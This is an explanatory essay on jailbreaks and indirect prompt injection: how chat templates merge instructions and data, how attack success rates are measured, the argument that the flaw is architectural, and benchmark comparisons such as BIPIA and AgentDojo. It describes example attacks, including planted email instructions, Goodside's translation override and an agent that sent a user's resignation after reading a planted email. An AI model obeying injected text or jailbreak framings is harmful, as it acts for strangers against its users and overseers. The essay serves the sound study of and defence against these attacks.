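# Are more capable language models easier to exploit, and is the weakness built into their architecture?

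## How a language model reads a prompt, and what counts as exploiting it

A large language model is a program that produces text, such as an answer, a summary or code, one fragment at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next fragment is, given the text so far, and chooses one. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and companies also connect them to email, files and web browsers. Developers train the models to refuse some requests and to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. Attackers look for inputs that defeat that training. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a stranger plants text in a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction.

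People often claim both that language models become easier to exploit as they reason better, and that no patch can remove the weakness because it comes from how the models take in text. To test either claim, we need to know roughly how a model turns a request into a reply and what researchers count as a successful attack.

### One email, one stream

An office assistant built on a language model might have a standing instruction from its developer to help staff with their mail and be brief. An employee asks it to summarize the latest email from the caterer. The software fetches the email, which moves Thursday's lunch from noon to one o'clock. At this point, the instruction, the request and the email are separate pieces of text, from three authors whom nobody would trust equally.

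Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* how software combines these messages. Each message is labelled with a role, and the software turns the list into one sequence of tokens, the words and word-parts that a model handles as numbers. It also inserts role tags, special markers that show where the system's text, the user's text or a tool's output begins. For the office assistant, the sequence contains the system tag, the developer's instruction, the user tag, the employee's request, the tool tag and the caterer's email, in that order. Many formats then end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that if the developer leaves that marker out, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it, because the model works by continuing text and has learned replying as a format.

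Models that work this way are autoregressive: they write one token at a time, each predicted from all the tokens before it. In symbols, the probability of a sequence of n tokens is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For a reply y₁, …, yₘ to a prompt x, the same rule gives the reply's probability as P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) and so on to the last token. Suppose the reply is "Lunch starts at one", each word is a token, and the model assigns the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 respectively. The reply's probability is then about 0.32. The software usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the stream and repeats, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls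 how often unlikely tokens come up.

The developer's instruction, the employee's request, the caterer's email and the role tags are all part of x, to the right of the bar, and all arrive in the same form. A tag changes the probabilities of what follows because of training. Careful software can guarantee that no characters in an email become a real role tag, but it can't similarly control how the email's ordinary words affect the prediction.

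### What training puts on top

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues any passage plausibly, and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation.

The developer then trains the model further on conversations with the role tags in place. The usual sequence, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is to train on examples of ideal answers supplied by people and then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of output that human raters preferred. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It also teaches an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and user text outranks the output of tools. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour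 give each instruction an authority level, and the instruction with the higher level takes precedence in a conflict. A user can ask the model to mock him, because the default against abuse ranks low, but no user can override the rule against helping with a bomb. This training does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, and NIST notes that attackers can aim to re-enable the capabilities that later training suppressed.

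Before answering, reasoning models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning under its own tag. They then predict the answer from that reasoning and all the other text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what each tag should convey. User text needs a response but may be hostile, tool text is outside material that the model should use but never obey, and the chain of thought is the model's own work, which it should trust and act on. The tags therefore mark how much authority text has as well as who wrote it, and an attacker who could make text pass as coming from a higher role would gain that role's authority.

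### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, a user asks for a fake customer review from a model trained not to write them. The model refuses, so the user asks for the review as a character's line in a play, and the model writes it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. Suppose the caterer's email also contains an instruction, addressed to any AI that reads it, to end every summary with praise for the caterer's desserts. If the praise appears in the summary, though the employee didn't ask for it, the injection has worked.

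Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has long objected to people using the term interchangeably with jailbreaking. Willison (2024) defines jailbreaking as subverting the safety filters built into a model, whereas prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. Usage still varies. NIST uses the category "direct prompt injection" for users who override a developer's instructions, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. Classifying attacks by who the attacker is remains more practical, because that determines whom a defence has to protect.

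Even when the attacker has been identified, people can disagree about whether anything went wrong. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to statements that Willison collected, Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security flaws, then complied when the testers asked it to fix the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, called this "the model working as intended", since defenders need such a model to repair flaws. Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak. A reliable count of successful attacks therefore requires a clear policy on what the model should refuse.

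### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). A researcher runs the attack on each of a list of harmful requests, and a human or automatic judge marks the responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the common version of ASR as the share of requests for which at least one of up to K responses passes the judge. Despite its name, this version measures how many requests succeed at least once, which is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works.

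The number of attempts therefore matters enormously. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 98% in 392. The figure of 392 attempts comes from an earlier study that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes. The study tested a Llama 2 model, released by Meta in 2023, and reported an ASR of 89% for one attack and 31% for a rival. It concluded that the first attack was more effective, but that attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had one.

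Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response passed the judge. The best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, under a different judge. Resending a request looks nearly as effective here as using a purpose-built jailbreak, but the 83% is inflated. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that many of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, are not harmful.

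The formula assumes that attempts are independent and targets are equally vulnerable, but real attacks break these assumptions. An attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last can do better than the formula predicts. Unequal targets reduce the benefit of repeated attempts. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, even after a hundred tries at each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula gives 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some targets were much harder to break than others.

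Other measurements of the same model gave much lower attack success rates. Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% in browser use with new safeguards on. The attacker again had 100 attempts per environment, but Anthropic counted the share of individual attacks that worked. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, the rate was 0.5%, and an attack counted as successful only if it also concealed itself from the user. These rates aren't comparable with the 63% because the figures don't share a denominator and a definition of success.

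Judges bring errors of their own. Nguyen and colleagues tested the trick of translating a request into a language that is rare in training data, on three open models. A judge that merely looked for phrases of refusal scored it at 96.0%. A language model judging whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 had simply translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general form. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

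TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Take two models that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of each one's outputs. Depending on which way its mistakes fall, the judge can report 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This bears directly on comparisons between weak and strong models, whose answers differ in length and fluency and may well mislead a judge in different ways.

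A low success rate also applies only to the kinds of attempt that were tested. Willison (2026) pointed out that 6,000 failed injection attempts do not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts were independent and alike, the success rate p for attempts of that kind would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

### Two claims and four quantities

The capability claim is that, among models facing the same attacks with the same number of attempts, those with higher scores on general benchmarks are more exploitable. A stronger version is that reasoning ability itself is the cause. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tested how models reviewing scientific papers responded to instructions hidden in the papers. It proposed a form of the stronger version called the "Reasoning Trap", in which training a model to follow complex, multi-step instructions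 leaves it more open to attacks disguised as logic puzzles. This proposal was based on an unusually large effect in one capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same experiments also produced evidence against the capability claim, since an attack that raised a small open model's review scores by almost 14 points out of 35 had no effect on the proprietary systems. Correlations across models are also hard to interpret because a newer model usually differs from an older one in safety training as well as capability.

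The claim that the weakness is architectural has two parts. The first is that instructions and data reach the model in one token stream with no enforced boundary between them. The second is that no filter or further training can therefore eliminate the attacks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C states the first part without qualification but is more cautious about the second, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that an older flaw in database software was. He still recommends measures that make attacks rarer or less damaging, so he thinks the attacks can be reduced even if they can never be eliminated.

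The claim that more capable models are easier to exploit does not imply that the weakness is built into their architecture, or vice versa. Weak and strong models read the same kind of token stream, so a flaw in that stream cannot by itself explain why one would be easier to exploit than the other. Greater capability could also make models easier to exploit for some reason that training will eventually fix.

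"More exploitable" is also ambiguous, which causes much of the disagreement over the capability claim. It can mean that attacks succeed more often, as measured by ASR. Capability does not reliably predict this rate. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, found GPT-5 easier to compromise than both the later GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

"Easier to exploit" can mean that a wider range of attacks works. A request in cipher is useless against a model that cannot decode it, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that better reasoning makes more complex disguises possible. NIST calls the gap that such attacks use mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model has learned to understand the input but its safety training did not cover it. New attacks may become possible as a model grows more capable, even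 while its developer blocks old ones, so the range can widen as the average success rate falls.

It can also refer to the yield of a successful attack, meaning how much of the model's capability the attacker gets. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. If risk is roughly the success rate times the share of performance kept (about 67% for Haiku 4.5 and 92% for Opus 4.6), jailbreaks would have to succeed over a quarter less often on Opus 4.6 for the two risks to be equal. Opus 4.6 is also more capable to begin with, so the difference in success rates would have to be larger still.

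Finally, attackers become more skilled as they use better models. This need not leave the target worse off: OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained to find attacks automatically, so that the company's developers could fix the weaknesses before release. But an outsider with the same skill would raise attack success rates.

Even when exploitability is measured only by how often attacks succeed, whether a more capable model is easier to exploit can depend on who is attacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test listed. But in agent tests without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison.

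## 2022 to 2025: the argument that the flaw lies in the design

In 2022, programmers who built products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, wrote a prompt and added the customer's text to the end. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that this text could override the prompt. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it.

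The next day, Willison called this a security exploit in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases. The startup Preamble had already reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May but kept the report private until 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble's Jonathan Cefalu had called it "command injection", according to a copy of Wikipedia's article at PrivacyTools. Both names group the flaw with SQL injection, in which a computer runs somebody's data as commands. Within days of Willison's post, strangers had got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to threaten to overthrow the US president.

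Those strangers typed their instructions to the bot directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form of the attack, in which the instructions are placed in a page that the model retrieves for someone else. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications built on GPT-4, keeping the planted pages off the public web. The tests proved that the attack was possible, but they reported no success rates, which they said are hard to measure in free-flowing conversations. They did note that their injections often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They also argued that having a model process untrusted text is similar to running a stranger's code.

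### From a bug to a property of the design

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that language models share a weakness with the telephone network of the 1960s, which sent its own commands along the same path as voices. A caller who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until a new system in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier argued that language models can't be fixed the same way, because people want a model's behaviour to change with its input, which makes the mixing of data and commands "a feature, not a bug". He wrote, loosely, that the models modify themselves in response to input. A prompt changes only what the trained network predicts next, not the network itself,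 but that is enough for his argument.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already suggested that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology", in a post quoted in Physea Labs' *Can prompt injection be fully prevented?* David C's post of December 2025 explained why at length. Two weeks later, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about a browser whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI compared the problem to online scams and did not mention architecture, but an outside researcher, George Chalhoub of University College London, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that prompt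 injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

By June 2026, the structural explanation had become the usual one at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which reports on OWASP's review of AI agents, traces the root cause to the architecture, in particular the single token stream. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for a security company, made the same diagnosis at a conference that month.

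These statements agree closely, partly because the people who made them read one another. David C links to both Willison's and Preamble's accounts, and Fogel borrowed one of Willison's rules of thumb. Well-placed people have repeated what amounts to one argument, so the number of statements adds little to its strength.

Most of these people also avoid calling the flaw permanent. Schneier expects a researcher to separate the two paths someday. Fogel spoke of what defenders must do until models can enforce privileges. David C is less consistent, because a few paragraphs after his "may never" he writes that the risk can't be mitigated. The argument supports the cautious wording better.

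### What a database can guarantee

Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the name early, and the database then reads the rest of the text as part of the command. In Willison's example, the added text deletes the table of users.

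Parameterised queries prevent this by having the programmer write the command with a placeholder for the name and supply the name separately. Some databases work out the structure of the command before they look at the name. In other cases, the connecting software rewrites any quotation marks in the name so that the database treats them as ordinary characters. Either way, the name fills one slot in a structure the programmer has already fixed, and nothing typed there can add a command. This holds for every possible input, and a programmer can confirm it by reading the code, without trying any attacks.

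A parameterised query fixes only what the database does with a visitor's text. It doesn't check whether the text is true, so a visitor can still type another customer's name or store a false address.

Willison at first hoped that OpenAI would offer parameterised prompts, with the instructions in one field and named blocks of data in others. A reader replied that one variant of GPT-3 already took an instruction and an input separately, and that injections in the input still worked. This is weak evidence against the idea, since a product can have two fields and still join them into one stream before the model reads them. But by April 2023 Willison had concluded that parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the current architecture.

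Prompt injection is hard to prevent because prompts have no formal syntax for a program to check. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a programmer known as glyph, who contrasted it with SQL injection, where the defences correct syntax errors. A database can tell a name from a command by its position, but if an assistant is told to "Summarize the caterer's email, and if he wants a headcount, give him one", what it should do depends on what the email means.

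Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, argues instead that the big difference is that a database is deterministic, whereas a language model generally isn't. Randomness makes attacks less predictable, but removing it would not restore the guarantee, because a model that always chose the most likely token could still follow the same planted instruction every time.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

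David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it encourages developers to wait for a fix like the parameterised query. He prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them.

Suppose an office's printing service can write to every folder because it keeps the billing records. An employee who isn't allowed to change those records asks the service to save a document under the billing file's name, and the service overwrites the file. A programmer can fix this by making the service check each request against the sender's permissions, which works because the service can identify the sender.

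The office assistant from the earlier example has the employee's access to the mailbox. If the caterer's email asks it to forward last month's invoices, the software should check the caterer's permissions, and the caterer has none. But the assistant issues the command, which the model computed from the employee's request and the caterer's email together, and nothing in the command shows which of the two led to it. Asking the model would only produce another prediction from the same text. This is what David C means by "inherently confusable". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the software check whose request led to a command, but here the only answer available to check is the model's guess.

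He concludes that developers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can. He also recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The assistant would then be unable to forward anything while reading the caterer's email. The rule is attractive because it does not depend on the model's judgement, but the employee could no longer ask the assistant to read the email and send the caterer whatever he needs.

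### The argument in five steps

Put together, the structural argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one token stream.
2. Any token in the stream can influence the output.
3. The authority of a piece of text is therefore something the model has learned to respect, and nothing enforces it.
4. Learned behaviour errs on some inputs.
5. Attackers search for those inputs.

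The conclusion is that training can make prompt injection rarer but can't eliminate it.

The first step was true of GPT-3's ordinary interface, where the developer's words and the customer's formed one string. Current chat formats add role tags, which careful software can stop an attacker from typing, and training gives the tags some effect. David C therefore goes too far in saying that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". An SQL placeholder reliably marks text as data, and the database engine always treats it that way. Prompts can mark data just as reliably, but there is no guarantee that the model will treat the marked text as data.

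The single stream therefore matters less than people tend to suggest. A designer could feed instructions and data into the network through separate inputs, but the network would still have to combine them to write a summary. Separate inputs might make the distinction easier to learn, an idea researchers have tested since 2024, but they would not enforce it by themselves.

The second step holds because the product would be useless otherwise. Write s for the instructions of the developer and the employee, d for the email and y for the reply. Complete isolation of the email would mean that

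P(y | s, d) = P(y | s)

for every possible email. The summary could then never mention that lunch has moved to one o'clock. What the office wants is weaker. If t is the task that the assistant carries out, the email should affect the reply without affecting the task:

P(t | s, d) = P(t | s)

A database with parameterised queries satisfies an equation of this kind, because the programmer fixes the operation before the visitor types anything. A language model has no separate step at which a programmer could fix t. Even when a reasoning model writes out a plan first, it predicts that plan from the whole stream. Some requests also require breaking the second equation. If the employee says "fill in the caterer's form the way he asks", the caterer's instructions become part of the task. The assistant then has to judge which of those instructions the employee would want it to follow, and it can't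 decide this by a rule about where text came from.

The third step is sound for the model alone, but not for the software around it. An assistant without permission to send mail cannot send any, whatever tokens it receives, and several designs since 2024 have enforced separation from outside the model in this way. Adding a second model as a filter helps less. Greshake and colleagues note that the same attack may also work on a filter model that follows instructions, while a simpler one may fail to recognise a disguised instruction.

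The earlier steps describe how models work, while the fourth generalises from experience. The argument depends more on this step than on the single stream, because a model that reads a single stream of tokens could in principle still learn to heed the tags perfectly. Greshake and colleagues based their doubts on a decade of research into attacks on machine learning, which had produced no clear-cut defence. Theorists have since tried to derive the fourth step mathematically, but their assumptions are open to dispute.

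A weaker version of the argument, that nobody can show a given model never errs, is hard to deny. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible messages of 50 tokens, too many to test, whereas a programmer can check an SQL query by reading a few lines of code. In 2022, Willison called provability a big part of the problem, and added that developers have to start over with each new version of a model, since it may interpret the same prompts differently. A bank that needs assurance before it deploys an agent is in much the same position whether a flaw exists or nobody can rule one out. But the difference matters for the claim that no patch will ever work, because a better method of verification could make it possible to rule flaws out.

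OpenAI has automated the search in the fifth step by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the injection. This cycle repeats several times. The attacker found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed, and OpenAI then trained the agent to resist those strategies.

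This shows that a determined searcher could still find weaknesses, but outsiders have a harder time because they don't see the agent's private reasoning. Someone who plants text in an email may never learn why the attack failed. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can expose them. The argument therefore doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Training that makes each weakness ten times as hard to find is compatible with all five steps, and is what OpenAI says it is aiming for.

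The incident record also leaves the size of the problem uncertain. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for its 2026 list of risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but that it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident count alone. OWASP says few clean exploits reach the databases because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried.

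### Why jailbreaks need a different argument

If somebody did build a model with a perfect boundary, in which no email or web page could ever act as an instruction, the caterer could no longer plant praise for his desserts. But the boundary would not stop the user who wants a fake review from asking for it as a line in a play. His request comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions. The model has to judge whether this instruction is acceptable, and knowing for certain who wrote it does not help.

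The two kinds of attack partly overlap. A jailbreak can work by making the user's text look like the developer's, and a perfect boundary between the two would stop that kind. More generally, a jailbreak gets the model to break a rule that outranks the user. But the first three steps of the argument explain how a stranger's text gains authority it should not have, and most jailbreaks can be explained without them.

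The last two steps do carry over. Models learn to refuse, they make mistakes on some inputs, and users search for those inputs. This is a reasonable argument for expecting jailbreaks to persist, but it doesn't depend on the single token stream. It would apply equally to a system with entirely separate channels if the system had learned from examples what to refuse.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different remedies. The Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection but treats its prevention separately. Developers can reduce injections through system prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison objected to confusing moderation,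 which keeps a model from producing bad content, with security, which keeps an attack from leaking private data or setting off tools. A company can limit the damage from a prompt injection by removing the assistant's access to email. If the answer itself is harmful, removing access doesn't help, and the company has to stop the model from writing the answer or intercept it afterwards.

### People fall for messages too

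Call centre staff also follow instructions from people who have no right to give them. Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, a comment on Willison's first posts, compared prompt injection to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. OpenAI made the same comparison three years later. Cefalu, commenting on the newsletter Latent Space, put prompt injection among the problems that "would affect even an Artificial General Intelligence".

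If they are right, the flaw existed before language models did. A bookkeeper can be tricked into paying a forged invoice, even though people don't use role tags or predict tokens. Anyone who acts on what they read can be harmed by reading something false, so it seems odd to blame this on the architecture of language models.

But the bookkeeper and GPT-3 made different mistakes. The bookkeeper knew that the invoice came from outside the firm, but believed a lie in it. GPT-3 followed an instruction in the text it was supposed to translate, and Goodside's sentence contained no lie. A human translator, warned that the text might contain directions, would have translated the insult into French, because she would have known that the directions didn't come from her employer. In the demonstration that OpenAI published, a user asked the Atlas agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent read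 a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A human assistant would probably have asked the user before sending a resignation.

Better separation of instructions from data might keep a model from mistaking who is speaking, but it would do little to protect the model from lies. Similarly, after AT&T moved its telephone network's commands to a separate channel, callers could no longer control the network by whistling into the phone, but a swindler could still call someone and lie.

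Calling the weakness architectural can mean two things. It can mean that the flaw lies in how present models take in text. A new design might then fix it, as Schneier expects, and experiments on models can test whether it does. It can also mean that any system is vulnerable if it acts on messages in ordinary language from people it can't trust. No change to the network would remove that weakness, and the remedy would be the kind of safeguard that firms already use with staff, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. OWASP took this view in its 2026 list, where it told developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit what happens when one is fooled.

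In one respect, the comparison with people understates how vulnerable the models are. A swindler usually gets one try at a bookkeeper, who may remember him afterwards. OpenAI's attacker could rehearse against a simulated copy of its target any number of times, and the copy kept no memory of earlier attempts.

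## 2022 to 2024: signs that larger models were easier to exploit

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups of researchers compared stronger and weaker models and found that certain attacks worked more often on the stronger ones. All the models process their input as a stream of tokens, so that design can't explain the difference. The early studies suggest more than one explanation, and under some of them the stronger models would be no easier to fool than the weaker ones.

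### A task that larger models got wrong

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get bigger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners among its 99 entries, one of which tested prompt injection. Each of that task's 1,000 prompts told the model to repeat or capitalize some sentences without following any instructions in them. A few ordinary sentences came next, each with the correct output, and then a sentence containing a command. The model was supposed to copy the command like any other sentence. Its score was its loss on the correct output:

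loss = −log P(correct output | prompt)

A loss of zero means that the model was certain of the correct output, and the loss grows as that probability shrinks.

The organisers ran several series of models, from small ones trained with about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to large ones trained with about 10²³. In every series, loss fell until about 10²¹ operations and then rose. McKenzie and colleagues think that the smallest models couldn't copy at all, that mid-sized ones learned the pattern, and that the largest began to obey the command instead of copying it. The highest losses among large models came from two series that had extra training based on human ratings, which tends to make models better at following instructions.

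Most of the other models had only been through pretraining, so nobody had taught them to rank one instruction above another. The task therefore shows what can happen when models get better at following instructions without that training. It is weak evidence about models whose developers have also taught them which instructions to ignore.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a rising loss doesn't necessarily mean more successful attacks, either. Suppose a model gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 on eight prompts out of ten and 0.1 on the other two. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.54. If a larger model fails on the same two prompts but gives their correct outputs a probability of only 0.001, the average loss nearly triples to about 1.47, even though the number of failures is the same.

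Extrapolating from such curves is risky. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of the eleven prize tasks, performance recovered once the models were large enough. Performance on the prompt injection task had instead improved at first and then worsened as models grew, but that trend could reverse again.

### GPT-4 against GPT-3.5

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard benchmarks. But when the models continued passages chosen to draw out offensive language, each produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about a third of the passages. When also told to disregard the content policy, both did so for almost every passage, even harmless ones. Under these instructions, GPT-4's worst continuations of the harmless passages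 were more toxic, averaging 0.91 on an automated scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5.

Other tests gave larger gaps. The researchers asked both models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. When the system prompt went from permitting offensive answers to demanding bias against the targeted group, agreement rose by 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4. In another test, the models had to say whether each of 200 immoral acts was wrong. When told to treat anything as acceptable, GPT-3.5 accepted 20% of the acts and GPT-4 accepted all of them. Under a vaguer instruction, GPT-3.5 accepted more of the acts than GPT-4 did, 33% compared with 14%.

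Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead because it follows instructions more precisely. This is plausible, but many of the misleading instructions were in the system prompt, which a ChatGPT user normally can't write. A model that obeys the system prompt is following the instruction hierarchy. The tests mostly show what a malicious developer, or an intruder with access to the developer's prompt, could get from GPT-4. The researchers also mention a concern that GPT-3.5 gave little weight to system messages, which would explain some of its apparent resistance.

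The same tendency to follow instructions could protect people. In one test, the system prompt told the models to keep personal information private, and a user then asked for it. GPT-3.5 revealed phone numbers, passwords and other information, while GPT-4 protected all 18 kinds tested. GPT-4 began to leak information only after the researchers added examples of an assistant doing so.

### Twenty-five models and ten agents

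Comparing two models can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other differences between them. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested 25 models on a benchmark called BIPIA. The models answered questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, or summarized articles, and each text contained a planted instruction. The researchers measured capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

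GPT-4 had the highest Chatbot Arena rating and was also the most vulnerable, following 31.0% of the planted instructions on a single attempt each. GPT-3.5 came second on both measures, at 26.2%. Across all 25 models, the correlation between rating and attack success was 0.64. It was 0.66 for text tasks and about zero for code. Yi and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena doesn't measure coding skill specifically, and they note that GPT-4 recognised some of the malicious code and refused to comply.

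The two OpenAI models account for much of the overall correlation. Without them, it falls to about 0.40, based on the published figures for the other 23 models. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating but followed only 8.0% of the instructions, fewer than most of the weak models did.

Comparisons within a family of models are more informative, because developers usually train the different sizes similarly. Llama 2 Chat followed 15.0% of the instructions at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), 16.8% at 13 billion and 18.7% at 70 billion. Vicuna, another open family, followed 10.5%, 12.9% and 16.2% as its size increased, and the larger of two MPT models did worse than the smaller. Only the WizardLM family stayed flat. This is reasonable evidence that, with roughly the same training, greater size made these models somewhat more vulnerable.

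Changing the training mattered far more. Yi and colleagues trained the smallest Vicuna to ignore instructions inside text marked as external, then tested it on types of attack it had not seen in training. The attack success rate fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Nobody adapted the attacks to the new training, so the true improvement was probably smaller, but these results suggest that capability alone does not determine how easy a model is to exploit.

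Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, moved the test to agents, which use tools to act for their users. Their benchmark pairs 97 tasks in email and calendars, workplace chat, travel booking and banking with attackers' goals, which gives 629 test cases. Software checks the final state of the simulated accounts, so no language model has to judge whether an attack succeeded. The table shows how ten models did against one fixed injection. The last column is attack success divided by performance on ordinary tasks.

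| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% | 0.17 |
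| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% | 0.43 |

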